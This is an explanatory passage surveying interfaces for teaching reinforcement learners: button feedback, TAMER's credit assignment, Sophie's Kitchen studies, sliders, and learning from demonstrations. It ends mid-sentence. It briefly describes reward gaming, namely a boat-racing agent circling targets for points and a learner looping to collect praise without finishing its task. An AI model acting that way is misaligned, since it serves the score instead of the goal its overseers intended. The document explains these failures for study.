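# Interfaces for teaching reinforcement learners, and what teachers cannot see

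## How a person trains a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores in future. In most textbook cases, other software computes the score. For example, a game engine counts points, or a simulator measures how far a walking robot has travelled. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person does some or all of the scoring, or guides the program in another way, such as moving a robot's arm through a task, speaking, or picking the better of two answers. People have trained robots, game-playing programs and chatbots this way. The person is the teacher, and the robot, program or model is the learner.

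### The vocabulary, on a small grid

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog on a grid of tiles. The dog had to reach a yellow goal tile as fast as possible without walking over the green tiles. Seven terms described the dog's situation.

- State, s: the situation of the environment at one moment. Here it is the tile on which the dog stands.
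- Action, a: one of the moves open to the learner, such as a step to the left.
- Policy, π(s, a): the learner's rule for choosing, written as the probability of taking action a in state s.
- Reward, r(s, a, s′): the number the learner receives for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′.
- Action value, Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γV^π(s′)]: the total reward to expect from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.
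- State value, V^π(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Q^π(s, a): the total reward to expect from this state under the current policy, which is the average of the action values weighted by how often the learner takes each action.
- Advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s): how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average from the same state.

Suppose the dog loses 1 point for each step and another 10 for each flower-bed tile, earns 20 for reaching the goal, and γ is 1, so delayed rewards keep their full value. Going straight up from the start takes four steps and tramples two beds, for a total of −4. A route that starts with a step to the right avoids the beds and takes six steps, for 14. A longer one that starts with a step to the left takes eight, for 12. If the dog always finishes the route it starts, these totals are the action values of the three first steps. If it goes left or right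 with equal probability, the state value at the start is 13. The step to the right then has an advantage of +1, the step to the left −1, and the step up into the flower beds −17. All of these values and advantages are written with the superscript π because they are specific to one policy, and they change as the dog learns.

The same terms apply loosely to language models. In the usual setup described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the state is a prompt, the action is the entire reply, and the whole reply receives one reward. The reply does not lead to a next state, so an episode usually lasts a single step.

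### Why a person has to supply the reward

A reward for the dog is easy to write down. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest scheme for a grid, which is −1 for every time step and 1 for reaching the goal. Rewards quickly become hard to write outside such toy worlds. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, take the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and nobody knows which function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure how well an egg is scrambled. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, ask how one would write equations for safe driving, and add that an aggressive driver and a defensive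 one would want different equations.

A rough approximation can teach the wrong behaviour, because the learner optimises whatever reward the designer wrote. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a program trained to drive a boat in a race. The program earned reward for hitting special targets along the track, and the highest-scoring policy was to keep hitting them instead of heading for the finish.

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither define nor perform. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the teacher to a sports coach, who can't match the athlete's performance but can improve it by commenting on it. They add that such guidance can speed up learning even where a reward function or a demonstration already exists. But Christiano and colleagues note that reinforcement learners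 may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person could watch and score. Teachers therefore judge a small sample, and the learner has to extrapolate from it.

### Two channels

Teaching sends information in two directions. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching*, distinguish "teaching feedback", which goes from the person to the machine, from "machine state", which goes back to the person. Machine state lets the teacher form a mental model, a set of beliefs about what the machine has learned and where it errs. The input channel carries the teacher's signal to the learner, through a device such as a button, joystick or microphone. The return channel carries facts about the learner to the teacher. It may be a screen, a light or a spoken question, but very often the teacher can only watch the learner act.

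Watching a robot does not always show a teacher what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues imagine a person teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair. After several demonstrations, the teacher still cannot tell whether the arm has learned to insert the legs or will snap them, and what the teacher thinks it has learned diverges from what it has actually learned. Running the robot repeatedly reveals parts of its learning, one situation at a time. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, from the MIT Media Lab, proposes a research programme in which the teacher guides the learner's exploration and the learner helps close this gap by conveying its progress.

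A good return channel would carry learner state, meaning the facts about the learner that affect how it will respond to teaching. Learner state has five parts, which the example of a household robot clearing a dinner table can illustrate.

- Policy. The robot currently puts wine glasses in the dishwasher four times out of five. A teacher who happens to watch the fifth time will think it has no such habit.
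- Perception. Its camera cannot distinguish crystal from plastic, so scolding it for rough handling of the crystal will make it slower with the picnic cups too.
- Uncertainty. It has settled on how to hold a plate and has no firm estimate of which shelf the plate belongs on. Another demonstration of the grip would be wasted.
- Knowledge. It has a map of the kitchen but none of the pantry, and "put it in the pantry" gives it nothing to act on.
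- Update rule. A thumbs-down might make only the last movement less likely, or everything the robot has done since it entered the room.

The learner's state is distinct from the environment's state s. MacGlashan and colleagues told their participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. All three dogs started on the same tile of the same grid, so the environment state was identical. Only their policies differed, and a picture of the grid could not show that. The researchers observe that a trainer who wanted to score an action exactly against the learner's policy would need to "peer inside" the learner; in practice the trainer estimates the policy from the actions. The trainer may also be unable to see what the learner perceives. The same team trained a wheeled TurtleBot robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy image features that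 the trainer never saw.

### How kinds of feedback differ

Feedback can take very different forms, such as a button press, a guided movement or a choice between two video clips. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions along which feedback varies, sorted into three groups.

The human-centred dimensions concern what the teacher is doing. The teacher may intend to evaluate behaviour, to instruct, or to describe something ("wooden surfaces need a special cleaner"), or may give feedback unintentionally, for example by grimacing. The feedback may be explicit, like a slider setting, or implicit, like a gesture. The teacher may also volunteer it or give it in answer to a query. Silence may signal agreement when the teacher is free to comment, but not when the teacher can only answer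 queries and so has had no chance to object.

The interface-centred dimensions describe what the feedback is about. A teacher may judge one behaviour by itself or compare several. The feedback may concern a particular instance, a general feature (such as a preference for blue pillows over green ones), or the teaching itself, as when a teacher admits to poor eyesight. The teacher may be responding to something they saw the learner do or something they only imagine.

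The model-centred dimensions determine what the learning algorithm receives: how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many different values it can take, and whether it is the only training signal. Metz and colleagues classify three familiar kinds of feedback differently on most of these dimensions.

| | Button press | Demonstration | Preference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate | Instruct | Evaluate |
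| Relation | One behaviour by itself | One behaviour by itself | Two or more side by side |
| Object | Behaviour the teacher saw | Behaviour the learner has yet to produce | Behaviour the teacher saw |
| Stretch covered | A step, a segment or an episode | Usually a whole episode | A segment or an episode |
| Possible values | Two, or a few on a scale | Practically unlimited | Two, for a pair |

A simple formal model underlies the classification. The interface records a raw measurement m, and a translation step φ turns it into a target (the piece of behaviour that the feedback concerns) and a feedback value. A slider setting is already a number, so it can serve directly as the value. For speech, φ has to be a model itself, such as a sentiment classifier that maps "I was not satisfied" to −1. The target can be hard to find even when the value is clear. If a teacher presses "bad" while a robot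 is moving, the software must still decide which of the last few dozen actions deserved it, which is the problem of credit assignment.

Metz and colleagues restrict their framework to the input channel. None of its nine dimensions covers how much the teacher knew about the learner when giving the feedback. Their formal model includes a "feedback state" that contains the condition of the learner and the information available to the person, but the classification does not use it. Two identical button presses are therefore classified the same way even if one teacher understands the learner and the other has misread it.

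### From clickers to chatbots

The idea of training machines by approval came from animal training. Animal trainers "shape" a behaviour by rewarding rough attempts at first and then closer and closer ones. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) turned this practice into a computational model and tested it on a mobile robot, which learned several distinct tasks from the same innate behaviour. Researchers also adapted clicker training, in which a click marks the moment of good behaviour and signals that a treat will follow, for software. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this approach trained agents with positive reward only.

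Cobot, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count among the first reinforcement learners to take in human feedback, introduced punishment. The program ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people chatted and acted by typing verbs. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, such as introducing two users, changing the topic or starting a word game. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish" at it, and the software also counted verbs like "hug" and "spank" as weaker versions of the same signals. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues logged 63,123 actions over five months in 2000, along with 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Of those users, 218 gave 20 signals or fewer. One user gave 594, and nearly all of Cobot's learning for that user favoured a word game called a roll call, which it ended up choosing for them with probability 0.99.

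Average reward, the standard measure of success, nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this partly to boredom and partly to satisfaction, since trainers stopped bothering to reward Cobot once it behaved as they wished. The experiment is also an early case of teachers misjudging a learner. Besides the nine actions it was learning to choose among, Cobot had an older set of canned responses that reward could not change. Some users could not tell the two apart and rewarded or punished a canned response, and the software then applied their feedback to the most recent learnable action. The users' opinions may have been sound, but their feedback became noise because they did not know how the software assigned it. How much harm this did is unknown, and Isbell and colleagues concede that nobody could rerun an experiment on a live community of that kind.

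Researchers then began to study the teachers themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) used a simulated robot to test an assumption behind earlier systems, that a reward from a person works like one from the environment. Other groups built algorithms specifically for human feedback, such as TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's scores.

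In 2017, Christiano and colleagues moved the field towards modern practice by replacing scores with comparisons. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People judged less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment, yet about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The contractors did not understand the algorithm and saw only the clips. Teaching can therefore still work when the teacher sees little of the learner, at least when a glance is enough to tell good behaviour from bad.

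From 2019 onwards, laboratories applied the method to language models and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert divides it into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and optimise the language model against that reward model. ChatGPT made the technique famous. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages, and most recent innovation has gone into tasks where software can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. People are left to judge the work that software cannot check, and a quick look is least likely to be enough for that work.

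Any interface between a teacher and a learner raises two questions. The first is what the teacher can express through the input channel. The second is what goes wrong when the return channel is poor. The teacher must then guess what the learner does, perceives, knows and is unsure of, and how it will respond to the next correction.

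## Buttons and sliders: turning approval into a learning signal

The simplest input channel is a pair of keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Pressing them gives the learner evaluative feedback, which rates its behaviour but leaves it to find out what would have been better. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argue that watching and judging a learner takes less expertise than advising it or demonstrating the task.

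TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns from a teacher's button presses alone. Earlier systems, such as Cobot, treated a person's approval as ordinary reward and passed it to a standard reinforcement learner. TAMER instead builds a model of the teacher's approval and uses its predictions to choose actions.

### From key press to action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER as a loop that runs once per time step.

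1. The program adds up the teacher's key presses since the last time step. The total, h, is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. If h is zero, the program skips to step 4.
2. It spreads the credit for h over the learner's recent actions.
3. It adjusts Ĥ(s, a), a model that predicts how much approval the teacher would give for action a in state s.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval, argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a).

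In the 2009 experiments Ĥ was a weighted sum of features, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a). One of the two test tasks was Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a falling piece and the features describe how that placement would change the board. After a press, the program combines the features of recent actions, weighted by their credit c, into F = Σ cₜfₜ. It then updates the weights by

w ← w + α(h − w · F)F,

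where α is a small step size. If the model predicted 0.2 and the teacher pressed "good" once, h is 1 and the error is 0.8. The weights then shift so that similar placements get higher predictions. The predictions need not match the teacher's own scale. As long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state as the teacher would, the learner behaves the same way.

The program skips the update when h is zero because a lack of feedback is ambiguous. The teacher may have looked away, or may have stopped responding because the learner already plays well enough.

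In step 4, the learner doesn't deliberately experiment. This is unusual, since reinforcement learners normally try some actions at random to find out what they are worth. Knox and Stone found that the teacher's feedback leads the learner to try enough different actions. When the learner does something wrong, the teacher punishes that action until its predicted approval falls below that of another, which the learner then tries. This fails if a better action exists that the teacher doesn't know about, because the teacher won't punish the adequate one.

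In the 2008 version, feedback on a move reached the model only after the learner had chosen its next move, so the learner could repeat a bad move once before the punishment took effect. A teacher who had just pressed "bad" could easily think the key had done nothing.

### Crediting the right action

A Tetris teacher has more than a second to judge each placement, but many tasks move faster. In Mountain Car, the other task in the 2009 study, the learner acts about every 150 milliseconds as it rocks a car back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. By the time a person has seen an action and pressed a key, the learner has taken several more.

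Knox and Stone dealt with this by estimating the teacher's reaction time. They assumed that each press is about a single action, and they gave every recent action credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, then an action that began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it receives

c = ∫ₑᵇ f(x) dx.

The credits for one press add up to 1. The density is zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that people cannot respond faster than that.

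Suppose that the teacher's delays are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, that each action lasts 0.2 seconds, and that the teacher presses "good" at 2.0 seconds. The probability density of the delay is 1/0.6 per second across that range, and the teacher can only have been responding to actions between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds.

| Action took place at | Delay, if the press was about it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
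| 0.8–1.0 s | 1.0–1.2 s | 0 |
| 1.0–1.2 s | 0.8–1.0 s | 0 |
| 1.2–1.4 s | 0.6–0.8 s | 1/3 |
| 1.4–1.6 s | 0.4–0.6 s | 1/3 |
| 1.6–1.8 s | 0.2–0.4 s | 1/3 |
| 1.8–2.0 s | 0–0.2 s | 0 |

Now suppose the teacher took 1.1 seconds to press the button. The action the teacher meant to praise, at 0.8–1.0 seconds, gets no credit, and three later actions share the praise instead. If the learner made a good turn and then drifted off course, the program has rewarded the drift. An occasional slow press does little harm, because many other presses outweigh it. A teacher who is always slow does more harm, because the praise goes each time to whatever tends to follow the good action.

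Errors in the estimate matter less when actions are longer. If a single action had run from 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, it would have contained both the teacher's real target and the whole range of possible targets, so the slow press would still have been credited to the right action.

A designer can also widen the range of delays. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) treats every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. This allows for slow teachers but spreads the credit for each press over more behaviour. The learner took about 20 time steps a second, so one press covered about 76 steps, and each step received a little over 1% of the credit. Teachers gave a signal roughly every 25 steps, so about three presses overlapped on each step. The learner had to use the pattern across many presses to work out which behaviour deserved the approval.

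The versions of TAMER also use the credit differently. The 2009 program makes a single correction, based on the credit-weighted mix of recent actions. Deep TAMER trains on each action separately, using the teacher's full score as the target and the credit as the weight of that example. A version for a physical robot splits the score among the actions, so each of the three actions in the example above would receive a third of a point.

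In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe how Knox taught five behaviours to Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, using a handheld remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. The robot chose whether to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still based on the distance and angle of an object that Knox moved around the room. One behaviour was to approach the object and stop about two feet away, the distance people keep in conversation. Another was to turn from side to side, as if in a tantrum, whenever the object was not in front of it. The successful sessions took between 4.7 and 27.3 minutes of active training.

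Although Knox had helped invent the algorithm, many of his early sessions failed, nearly always because what he saw differed from what the software registered. Nexi took a moment to speed up after each change of action, so the software registered the new action before Knox could see it and sometimes matched his button presses to the wrong action. In response, the team lengthened turns to 2.5 seconds and other actions to 1.5 seconds.

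The most common failure was in perception. Infrared cameras tracked the object, and when it left their range the software kept using its last known position. Knox was then judging Nexi's response to the object's actual position while Nexi was responding to the old one. The team added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions, though by then he also had an extra half-day of practice and a better training strategy. The alarm was a very simple return channel that signalled only that the robot's information was out of date, but this was enough for the teacher to know when feedback would be worthless.

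### Why TAMER ignores later reward

An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses actions to maximize its total reward over time. A TAMER learner considers only the approval it predicts for its next action, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. In most reinforcement learning, ignoring later rewards like this would be a serious mistake.

A person can approve of an action for its future benefits before the game awards any points. Suppose a Tetris player places a piece that clears no lines but leaves a slot for a long bar. The game awards nothing for it. Points arrive several pieces later, and a learner that depends on them has to work out which earlier placements helped. A person watching sees the slot and presses "good" straight away, having already judged that it will help later. If the learner then added the approval it expected for later moves, it would count those future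 benefits twice. The press labels the action, and learning from labels is easier than learning from delayed points.

A TAMER learner ignores later reward, which makes its task easier but the teacher's harder. As Knox and colleagues point out, the teacher has to convey the correct behaviour in every situation, such as turning left at a particular corner. If the learner took later reward into account, the teacher could simply reward it for arriving. The teacher must also be able to foresee the results of the learner's actions. When a robot loads a dishwasher, the teacher may not find out for an hour whether it stacked the glasses safely, so anyone who presses the button promptly has to guess. Knox and Stone named hidden behaviour and delayed results as cases that might require changes to TAMER. They later built an algorithm that learned from a person while taking distant rewards into account,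 but only in a grid world with 30 states.

In 2009, nine people used TAMER to train learners to play Tetris, and by the third game the learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best automatic methods of the period eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. In Mountain Car, 19 people trained learners that on average collected more reward over 20 episodes than a well-tuned standard algorithm, although the five weakest trainers' learners did somewhat worse than the algorithm. None of the trainers knew anything about the learner's features or algorithm, and in Mountain Car those without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

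Deep TAMER replaced the weighted sum with a neural network so that the learner could work from the screen images of the Atari game Bowling. Because 15 minutes of feedback is too little to train a large network from scratch, Warnell and colleagues first trained part of it to compress images from random play. They also stored each press and reused it many times. Nine people each trained a learner for 15 minutes. Six of the learners beat their trainer's own average score, and the other three matched it. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Neither game is difficult for today's systems, but RLHF still uses the central idea of fitting a model to human judgements and training the learner against it.

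### What people do with a reward button

TAMER relies on the assumption that teachers press a button to judge something the learner has just done. The experiment by Thomaz and colleagues suggests that teachers often mean something else. They built Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a virtual robot called Sophie has to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. To succeed, Sophie must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt.

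The game has around 10,000 states. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the total reward each action will lead to. The teacher could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse up for a larger green box or down for a larger red one. The instructions said that starting the drag on an object would make the message about that object, but the algorithm treated every reward the same way. The researchers included this option because they wanted to see what people would try to say with it.

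Eighteen people took part, and each earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked alone at the end. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not typical members of the public. All but one successfully taught Sophie the task.

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many participants used them to guide Sophie's next action. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. They were asking Sophie to pick it up, since the game begins with the bowl empty on the shelf and there was no achievement to praise. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Q-learning cannot represent such a request. If Sophie had just turned to face the shelf and the teacher rewarded the bowl, the algorithm recorded the turn as a good move.

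People also praised much more than they punished, and on average 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so Sophie's improvement can't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that participants may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a person, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from praise. Participants may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect, since a Q-learner shows no reaction to a negative reward until it returns to the same state. The study could not separate these two explanations.

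Finally, participants changed their strategy as they formed a mental model of Sophie. They gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and the rate rose through the first three quarters. The researchers had expected it to fall, because users of Cobot had lost interest. In interviews, participants said they had realized that their rewards were helping, even without an instant response. Many described Sophie as improving in sudden stages. A Q-learner looks this way from outside because the results of one attempt appear only when the next begins. Many also stopped using object rewards after correctly noticing that these had no special effect.

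So people can infer a good deal about an algorithm from behaviour alone, but doing so took these teachers time. They were most generous with rewards later in training, although Q-learning benefits more from early rewards.

### Positive reward cycles

Because teachers tend to praise more than they punish, a learner that tries to collect as much praise as possible may never finish its task. Suppose the virtual dog on the grid of tiles is one step from the goal, and its teacher gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away. Stepping onto the goal gives the dog 1 point and ends the episode. But the dog could instead keep stepping back and then forward without ever reaching the goal. Each round trip loses 0.5 and gains 1, for a net gain of 0.5. A loop of behaviour like this, whose rewards add up to more than zero, is called a positive reward cycle.

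Whether the loop beats finishing depends on the discount factor. The value of stepping back and then repeating the cycle forever is

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

| Discount factor γ | Finish now | Step back and loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

A learner that maximises total reward will never reach the goal if its discount factor, γ, is above about 0.82, even though the teacher correctly judged every forward step as right and every backward step as wrong. A TAMER learner, which ignores later reward, goes straight to the goal on the same feedback. The arithmetic also helps explain why Knox and colleagues found that nearly all earlier systems that learned from human reward discounted the future unusually heavily, including Sophie, with a γ of 0.75.

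If the teacher punished each step back more heavily, with −1, the round trip would earn nothing. But the teacher would have to know that the learner adds up rewards over time, and keep the total for every possible loop at or below zero. People who think of praise as information have no reason to track these totals.

Two different ideas of praise lie behind the trap. One treats praise as an incentive that the learner works to obtain, and the other treats it as a way of telling the learner that it did the right thing. The amount of praise the dog has collected matters only if praise is an incentive. If praise is communication, the dog gains nothing from hearing "yes, that way" again once it has understood.

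Some teachers stop giving feedback when the learner succeeds, which is some evidence for the second reading, that feedback is information rather than a wage. Teachers would have to keep paying a wage, but they can stop giving information once the learner has it. Cobot's users stopped rewarding it once it behaved as they wished. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could train the program to play any better. In a later study, displaying the learner's confidence or its past performance changed how much feedback TAMER trainers gave.

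Silence also means different things under the two readings. If a learner counts silence as a reward of zero and moves its estimate 30% of the way towards each new reward, the learning rate used for Sophie, an action it had valued at 1 drops to 0.17 after five silent repetitions. A teacher who stays silent out of satisfaction therefore causes the learner to gradually abandon good behaviour. TAMER avoids this by skipping the update when the teacher presses no key. However, if a distracted teacher lets a bad action pass, TAMER leaves a mistakenly high estimate of that action unchanged.

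### Separate outlets for guidance, encouragement and correction

If people use one reward bar to send several kinds of message, a designer can give each kind its own control. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab started with guidance. In a new version of Sophie's Kitchen, a teacher could right-click an object to place a yellow square on it, meaning "pay attention to this". Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If a square appeared, Sophie chose at random among the available actions involving that object, and otherwise chose as before. The green and red boxes still supplied the reward and the update rule was unchanged, so guidance affected only what Sophie tried next.

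Thomaz first trained 20 Sophies herself on a simplified version of the task, using a strict protocol. Guidance cut the average number of actions from 151.5 to 92.6. The researchers then compared ordinary players who had the guidance control with a group who could only give rewards.

| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
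| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The drop in actions overstates the time saved, though, because 368 pauses of 1.5 seconds add more than nine minutes of waiting. For a physical robot, the drop in failures would probably matter more, since each failure can break something. The team also had Sophie look at objects before acting, to show teachers when guidance would be useful.

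Teachers also comment on the future by giving warnings, as when people scold a dog that is about to steal food. An ordinary learner would apply such a warning to the harmless action that came before it. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* redesigned TAMER to accept feedback on intended as well as past actions, so that a robot could learn to avoid a disaster without causing one first. This requires the teacher to know what the robot is about to do, so Knox and colleagues planned to have Nexi signal its intentions through its capacity for social expression.

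The MIT Media Lab team more tentatively added a separate signal for general motivation, to test whether the surplus of praise came from a wish to encourage Sophie. In that version, the algorithm treated encouragement exactly like ordinary reward, so the signal could improve learning only indirectly, if players who could express encouragement separately used the reward bar more precisely. To benefit more from encouragement, the algorithm would have to stop treating it as a judgement of the last action.

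The third change gave punishment a visible effect. When a teacher sent a reward below −0.25, Sophie updated its estimates as usual and then, where possible, reversed its last action. For example, it put down the object it had picked up or turned back the way it had come. It could not reverse actions that used one object on another, such as adding eggs to flour.

In an online experiment with 97 players, this "undo" response reduced the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4, and the number of actions before the first success from 209 to 165. The total number of actions needed to learn the task fell from 256 to 224, but players varied so much that the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.095, even on a one-sided test). The clearest benefit was therefore safety. A learner that steps back when the teacher objects immediately avoids the states where disasters happen, long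 before its estimates have changed enough to keep it away.

With undo, the teacher could also see that a punishment had registered, because the new Sophie visibly responded to it, whereas the old one carried on as though nothing had happened.

However, reversal is only one way to interpret "no". Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, describe negative feedback as a comment on both past actions and what should happen next, and their two systems responded to it in opposite ways. Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned tasks from spoken instructions, responded to "not quite" by staying where it was and waiting for the teacher to lead it through the missing steps. Waiting suits an unfinished task, such as when a robot has switched on two of three lamps, and undoing suits a mistaken action, but the learner can't tell from a red box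 which situation it is in.

### Sliders and ratings

A slider lets the teacher say how good an action was as well as whether it was good. With two keys, a safe but slow route and an excellent one may both earn +1, and the learner has no reason to prefer either. With a slider, they might earn 0.3 and 0.9. A TAMER learner only needs to rank the actions in each state correctly, so the extra detail helps wherever it separates actions that would otherwise tie.

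Finer scores take longer to give. Sophie's game did not stop while the teacher adjusted the box, and if two rewards arrived during one action, Sophie received only the later one. In a fast task, the time a teacher spends choosing between 0.6 and 0.7 can make the learner apply the score to the wrong action. Graded scores therefore work better in slow tasks, or in interfaces where the teacher watches and rates a recording.

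Rating whole recordings removes the reaction-time problem but brings back the older problem of working out which moments deserve credit or blame. If a teacher gives a two-minute clip three stars out of five, the rating clearly applies to that clip, but it doesn't show which moments lost the other two stars. The software has to infer this by comparing many clips, much as a reinforcement learner traces a final score back to earlier moves.

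A rating can also reflect things that a task's official score leaves out. Mountain Car deducts one point per time step, so two runs that each reach the top in 150 steps have the same return of −150. The car may have rocked steadily in one run, but sat in the valley for 50 steps and then climbed efficiently in the other. A teacher might well rate them differently. That difference may be the most useful part of the feedback, since people usually supply feedback because nobody could write down a complete score. A designer who treats the official score as the truth will call it noise.

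But some differences between ratings do come from the teacher. Knox and Stone expected teachers to raise their standards as the learner improves, so that the same behaviour gets a lower rating later on. In 2008 they presented this as a finding of earlier research, but a year later they called it a conjecture they had not tested. If it is right, it causes more trouble with sliders than with buttons. Suppose a teacher gives the dog 0.8 early in training for its long route around the flower beds, and later, having come to expect more, gives 0.5 for the short one. A model that doesn't adjust for the change in standards ranks the long route higher, and the dog goes back to it. The teacher then has to mark the long route down until its estimated rating falls below 0.5, and may wonder why the dog has become worse.

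Knox and Stone's remedy was to give recent feedback more weight, which works when the learner returns to old behaviour often enough for the teacher to score it again. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, instead treats feedback as a judgement relative to the learner's current behaviour. Both remedies rely on an assumption about what the teacher was comparing the action with. A teacher could set the slider to 0.5 to mean "halfway to perfect" or "a little better than your usual".

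## Showing the task: kinesthetic teaching, joysticks and other controls

A demonstration shows the learner what to do, which a button press or a slider setting does not. The teacher performs the task with the robot while software records the movements as training data. In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher moves the robot's arm by hand. In teleoperation, the teacher controls the robot with a device such as a joystick, a virtual-reality (VR) controller, a sensor that tracks hand gestures, or a spacemouse, which is a knob that the user pushes and twists to direct movement in three dimensions.

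### Three uses for a recording

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it and then improve on the copy. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state, and reinforcement learning starts from that policy. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a large network this way to turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. The network first learned to imitate demonstrations of a task such as making an espresso. The robot then practised, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

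From those marks, a second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success, which gave an estimate of each action's advantage. If the prediction falls from 100 remaining steps to 80 over 10 steps of movement, the robot is 10 steps ahead of the prediction. The software used this estimate to label each action positive or negative, then trained the policy on all the actions and their labels. The team then ran the policy with the label set to "positive". This practice, along with some corrections by experts, more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures.

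Demonstrations can also stay in the training data throughout. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL that keeps 20 to 30 demonstrations in a separate store and draws half of every training batch from it and the other half from the robot's own experience. The robot earns a reward only when it completes the task, which it may never do if it starts out moving at random. A demonstration ends in success, so the algorithm can pass value back from there to the states that led to it. The team tested training without demonstrations or corrections on three tasks, and the robot failed every trial.

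This arrangement lets the robot work faster than its teacher. With a discount factor of 0.98, for example, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.36 as much as an immediate one, and a success 30 steps away is worth 0.55 as much, so the algorithm favours the faster route even if every demonstration was slow. HIL-SERL's policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies trained by imitation.

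Demonstrations can also serve as evidence about the reward. Luo and colleagues typically drove the robot around for about five minutes to collect 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one, then trained a classifier to tell them apart and used its output as the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best choice. Suppose a teacher steers the virtual dog along the six-step route around the flower beds instead of the four-step route across two of them. If each step carries a penalty of 1 point and the teacher chose the better route, the penalty for trampling two beds must be larger than the penalty for two extra steps, so each bed's penalty is more than 1 point. The demonstration can't show whether it is 2 or 10. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of inference with a model that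 interprets text and images, and uses the demonstrations to set the weight of each feature in the reward.

### What the device does to the data

All of these uses assume that the recording contains what the teacher meant. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, question this assumption. A person has no direct access to a robot's actions and has to work through some device x, so they write the recorded data as

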